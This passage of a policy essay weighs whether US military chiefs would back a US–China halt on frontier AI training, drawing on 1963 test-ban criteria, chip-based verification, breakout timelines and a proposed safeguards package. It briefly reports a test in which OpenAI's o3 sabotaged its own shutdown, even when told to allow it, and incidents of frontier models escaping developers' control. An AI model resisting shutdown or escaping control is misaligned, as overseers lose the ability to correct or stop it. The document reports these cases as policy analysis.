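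They first argue that China would cheat. They say American law would more or less make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not have to. They compare this to German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

Moscow's record is more mixed than that. It broke some rules but, according to New START's chief negotiator, kept within the central limits of the earlier START treaty. The important question about China is how much it could gain before the agencies noticed a violation, so a halt would not have to depend on trusting it. The German example is more troubling, because other governments knew about the violations and did nothing, so better satellites would not have helped them.

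The second premise is that limits favor whoever is behind. Dodge and Hochberg think China trails in large general-purpose models and in the chips that run them, so China would gain by "slowing everyone else down" while it tried to speed up. This argument assumes China would cheat, since a halt would preserve the American lead if China stopped too.

China could also catch up without cheating if a halt let anyone train models as capable as the best American one. American companies would stand still while China closed the gap, which would take about seven months on the estimate of the American lead cited earlier. A limit at or below China's present level would prevent that, but Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind indefinitely. Beijing therefore has most reason to refuse the limit most likely to satisfy the chiefs, unless Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind without a treaty or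 are afraid of losing control of AI themselves.

Their third premise is that nobody can inspect AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good argument against a treaty on how countries use AI, but inspectors would monitor a halt mainly by counting chips.

Dodge and Hochberg would prefer that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing. That alternative also depends on knowing where chips are, and they admit that enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted NVIDIA chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

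They could reply that even leaky export controls do some good because American companies keep improving their models, whereas a leak in a halt might let China overtake a country that had stopped. That is a real advantage of their policy, but it lasts only as long as the West controls the supply of chips and tools, which by the estimates they cite is five to ten years.

Export controls also do nothing about American models that resist control, because keeping a model away from China would not make it easier for Americans to switch off. Dodge and Hochberg take this danger seriously and cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still avoided it in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important", yet they recommend developing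 it as quickly as possible.

According to the article's closing note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part containing most of the inspection argument, working from a conversation with a co-author. That does not make the argument wrong, but senators would probably want to hear it from someone who has tried to inspect a data center.

### Former officials who are open to limits

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee in 2025 that the United States was in two races. One is with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wants the United States to win it. The other is the race to build superintelligence, which he thinks no country can win. He said that a treaty might be necessary, and that the two countries might reach a deal if they could put suitable verification in place.

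In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall said the United States probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese", because nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. He also called for tighter chip controls, early warning of foreign AI projects, and a Pentagon "twice as lethal at half the cost". The Joint Chiefs took a similar position in 1963, when they accepted a treaty together with programmes to keep the country strong. Beall didn't explain how verification would work, and he pointed out that an AI project, unlike a nuclear one, leaves no radiation to detect.

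Admiral Mullen, who endorsed New START as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, as did Beall. The statement, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that companies can do so safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. It is one sentence long and does not mention China, inspections or a limit on training. Mullen's signature is evidence that a former chairman accepts the goal of a halt, but he might still reject a particular treaty.

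Hardin names no serving member of the Joint Chiefs among the signatories, and no serving chief is known to have endorsed a halt. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think. Officers have little reason to comment on a treaty that nobody has proposed, and an officer who called for a halt would contradict Hegseth's orders to adopt new models faster.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of opinion below the senior leadership. It reports a survey of 111 practitioners and experts, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. When asked what kind of AI developers should prioritize, only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

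The main policy findings concern weapons, testing and the balance between speed and safety, so they don't show support for a halt. Respondents also rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risks. The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI, because the researchers recruited it through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the superintelligence statement. On the other hand, they stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, shortly before incidents in which frontier models escaped their developers' control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) quotes the survey's lead author as sure that these incidents would have influenced the results.

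### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Some of the officers who would advise the chiefs on a halt should already be studying more advanced AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Every chief has a deputy on the committee. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs it with the deputy secretary of defense, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau.

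The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. It must also forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are pursuing, and study whether commanders could override such systems. The law does not mention a treaty or a halt, but the chiefs would need much of this analysis to judge either. In 2000 they resisted lower warhead limits partly because nobody had asked them to study the numbers, and they could make the same complaint about a halt if the committee never looks at one.

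The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met, and no later announcement is known. The Pentagon did not have to announce either step, so the committee may be working quietly. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting a quarter. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may leave the report to subordinates and put off the harder disagreements.

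Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing in a March letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks was thinking about competition with China, but two of the topics he suggested would also belong in an intelligence estimate on a halt treaty: how well the United States could catch China developing AI in secret data centers, and whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side would gain "an enduring AI lead".

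The director of national intelligence, whose agencies would judge how well they could monitor a halt, is now also helping to run White House AI policy. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director would be one of its heads. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) listed Emil Michael of the Pentagon among the leaders and noted that the force has no authority in law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the White House would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. In 1979 Stansfield Turner could decline to say whether SALT II was verifiable because that was a matter for policymakers, but a director who also helped run AI policy would find that harder.

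### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

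Those are two different rules. A drone that picked its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second, depending on what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is far from a halt. Both countries can still train any model they like, and Bessent described no inspections. An agreement about use would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike.

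The armed forces probably give up little under the understanding, at least in its narrower form. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 percent of respondents said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent would forbid AI to start military actions that could escalate into a conflict between states. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American companies had to keep their technological lead, and he welcomed tighter limits on China's access to chips. The two presidents can evidently agree on a principle that neither side's generals object to, but a halt would require both to give up something they want.

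### The 1963 criteria applied to a halt

In August 1963 the chiefs judged the test ban by four criteria: the rival's lead, the effect of cheating, the ease of withdrawal, and any compensating advantages. No chief has publicly applied these criteria to AI, so the rest of this section is inference.

The chiefs would not accept limits if the other side had, or could gain, a significant lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. On this condition, a halt starts from a better position than the test ban did, because the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs in 1963, whereas the United States is now ahead in frontier AI. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. But according to Defense One (2026), the intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment describes a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI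 power by 2030. Officers have a reason to freeze the American lead now if they expect that strategy to work, but a reason to wait if they expect the lead to grow.

A halt would freeze only part of the competition. China could still catch up in drones, in narrow military systems and in how well its forces use existing models. It could also steal the best American model, because a trained model is a set of files. A stolen model is now out of date within months, but under a halt it would stay near the frontier for as long as the treaty lasted, because American companies could not restore their lead by training a better one.

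Cheating is the harder criterion. The agencies could probably find a very large hidden site but would probably miss a small one. An American lead would give them some extra time. The three-month breakout time calculated earlier for a hidden site assumed that one secret training run would give the violator a significant advantage. A country that started behind would have to draw level first, which takes

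$$T = \frac{L}{f}$$

where L is the American lead in months and f is the speed of the hidden programme as a fraction of the country's normal pace. Take a lead of seven months. A small hidden programme that progressed at a fifth of the normal pace would need 35 months to draw level. One that progressed at half the pace would need 14, and a very large one at full speed would need only seven. The sites that are easiest to hide would therefore also be the slowest to matter.

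That reassurance no longer holds if AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research by itself, as Banks suggested it might. The hidden programme would then accelerate, and even a small one might catch up quickly. In 1963 the chiefs could play down cheating because a few secret tests would have taught Soviet scientists only a limited amount, but nobody can confidently say the same about a secret AI project.

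Dodge and Hochberg add that under past treaties a cheating country kept learning about the weapons involved while an honest one stopped. This may be their best point. Under a halt, American analysts who had never seen a more advanced model might not know what signs of one to look for, or how much to worry if they found any.

In their July 1963 paper, the chiefs also wanted the United States to be willing to leave the treaty if it had reasonable evidence of a violation. For AI, that evidence might be missing chips, unusual electricity use or a defector's story, and Beijing could offer an innocent explanation for each. After the dismissals of 2025, analysts might also hesitate to report a violation to a president proud of his treaty.

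A treaty can easily allow withdrawal on three or four months' notice. But that right is of little use to a country that has lost the ability to train new models, and China would have the same right.

The strongest argument for a halt concerns compensating advantages. In 1963 these were mostly diplomatic, such as a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing. A halt could prevent someone from building an uncontrollable AI, which would endanger American forces whichever country built it. Some national security professionals already think the risk is too high. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050, and what probability of this society should accept, at most, in exchange for AI leadership. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

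The chiefs are not experts on loss of control, though, and would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another. When respondents to the same survey estimated how likely AI was to be operating outside human control within ten years, the middle half of their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. A chief could therefore find a respectable expert to support almost any conclusion. Hegseth has already said that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

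Most serving chiefs would probably oppose a halt today or ask for more time. They could accept a limit low enough to preserve the American lead, but they would have trouble accepting the risk of hidden work while monitoring devices remain untested. A serious accident with an AI system or a successful trial of those devices could change their minds.

The intelligence agencies might be easier to persuade about monitoring, because a halt would give them declarations and inspection reports to compare with their own information, as the chemical weapons treaty does. But the NSA wants access to every new model it can get, whereas the agencies did not use chemical weapons.

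### A safeguards package

If the chiefs bargained as they did in 1963, they would ask for domestic programmes in return for their support. Each of the four safeguards from 1963 has a rough equivalent for AI, and three of those equivalents could be drafted generously enough to defeat the halt.

| 1963 safeguard | Possible AI equivalent | Version that would defeat the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | Better use of existing models, and new narrow military systems | A military exemption for frontier training |
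| Modern laboratories | Laboratories that test and secure existing models | Laboratories that look for cheaper ways to train |
| Readiness to test in the atmosphere | Chips, staff and plans for resuming training | A restart so quick that neither side has any warning |
| Better monitoring | More money to track foreign chips, data centers and research | None obvious |

The armed forces could get a lot from the first of these without training new frontier models. A president could pay to connect existing models to military data, build more drones and give staff better software.

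The Joint Chiefs might also ask for the Pentagon to keep training AI in secret, much as underground tests let their predecessors keep developing new warheads after the 1963 test ban. If the United States kept that right, China would demand it for its own military. A halt would then stop the companies but leave the two militaries racing in secret, with less outside scrutiny than the companies have now.

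Post-training, the further training of existing models, is a harder case. The armed forces would reasonably want to adapt models to their own work, and the draft treaty described earlier permits a small amount of this. A higher limit for military users would let them improve models that are already powerful, at sites where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

AI laboratories would be harder to safeguard than nuclear laboratories were in 1963, because the government owned the nuclear ones. Private companies employ most frontier AI researchers, and a president can't promise that Google will keep paying people whose main work a treaty has banned. The president would probably need long contracts with the companies or a new government laboratory.

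Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon assess the value of a secure, "Department-led project" to develop AGI, but a halt would prohibit such a project. A government laboratory that tested existing models, secured them against theft and studied how to control them would fit a treaty much better. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner made the related recommendation, in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that AI companies help build testing capacity inside and outside government instead of putting all their resources into "the capability race everyone is already running".

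Even a testing laboratory could weaken a halt. Researchers who learn why a model works may also learn how to train one more cheaply, and an inspector would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart. Restricting the laboratory's supply of chips would help by giving its staff fewer chances to try new training methods at scale, though they could still come up with those methods.

The chiefs would probably care most about readiness to resume training. If the United States kept its chips working, its engineers employed and its plans up to date, China would have less to gain from cheating. But China would keep the same readiness, so both countries could break out of the halt faster.

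Readiness also can't satisfy the timing test by itself, because training a matching model takes about as long as the violation did. The United States needs a lead as well. Suppose, as before, that the response takes four months and the lead is seven months. A hidden programme running at full speed would catch up in seven months, so the agencies would have three months to notice it. If it ran at half speed, it would need 14 months, and they would have ten. This safeguard therefore depends on setting the limit low enough to preserve the lead and on preventing theft of the best American models.

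False alarms would be another problem. If both governments could restart within days and each feared restarting second, a misread satellite image might end the halt. A required period of consultation would reduce that risk, but it would offset some of the time saved by staying ready to restart.

The United States eventually stopped funding its readiness to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. During a halt on frontier AI, the chips needed to resume training would probably be better maintained, because they would be running existing models every day. Keeping engineers ready would be harder, because they would lose practice if they were not allowed to train frontier models, and many would leave.

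More money for monitoring is the easiest safeguard to accept. Harrigan also proposed a Pentagon unit that would work with the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to follow China's progress towards AGI, and would write a classified assessment at least once a year. He wanted it for competition with China, but it would be just as useful for a halt. The agencies would need the money well before a treaty took effect, to look for existing hidden sites.

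A halt would also need protection against theft, a safeguard the chiefs of 1963 had no reason to request. Soviet spies could steal the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build it. Someone who steals a model has a working copy and needs only enough chips to run it.

### Who might object to the package

Supporters of a halt might complain, as I. F. Stone did about the test ban, that the safeguards mattered more than the treaty. The package would speed up military use of AI in targeting, drones and cyber operations, and some people want a halt partly because they fear those uses. It could still do better than the 1963 bargain, which moved nuclear tests underground and let weapons development continue, because a package without a military exemption would not permit frontier training anywhere. A president who granted that exemption to win over the chiefs would defeat most of the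 treaty's purpose.

Beijing might object too, as Moscow may have done to the safeguards of 1963. Chinese officials could easily read American plans to restart training as preparation to break the treaty, and American officials would read Chinese plans the same way. The two governments could reduce this suspicion by negotiating in the treaty how prepared each side may be to restart, though the chiefs would then have less freedom to set their own terms.

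Safeguards are meant to make cheating easier to detect and less rewarding. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably object that no programme in the United States changes what the Chinese Communist Party wants. That is correct, but safeguards don't have to change it. They would not win over senators who reject any treaty with China, just as they did not win over the test ban's opponents in 1999.

Money alone would probably not win over the chiefs, since Hegseth and Congress are already eager to spend on military AI. In 2010 the Pentagon valued New START partly as a way to get funds that Congress had refused, but a halt would offer less of that leverage. A president might have more success by involving the chiefs early, as Obama did with New START. The president could ask the steering committee which military tasks existing models cannot do, and how much American forces would lose if no better model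 arrived for five years.

A year-long study like the one behind New START could be out of date by the time it was finished, because the models would have changed. A test of monitoring devices in a working American data center, with NSA specialists trying to defeat them, might be quicker and would give the chiefs evidence they now lack.
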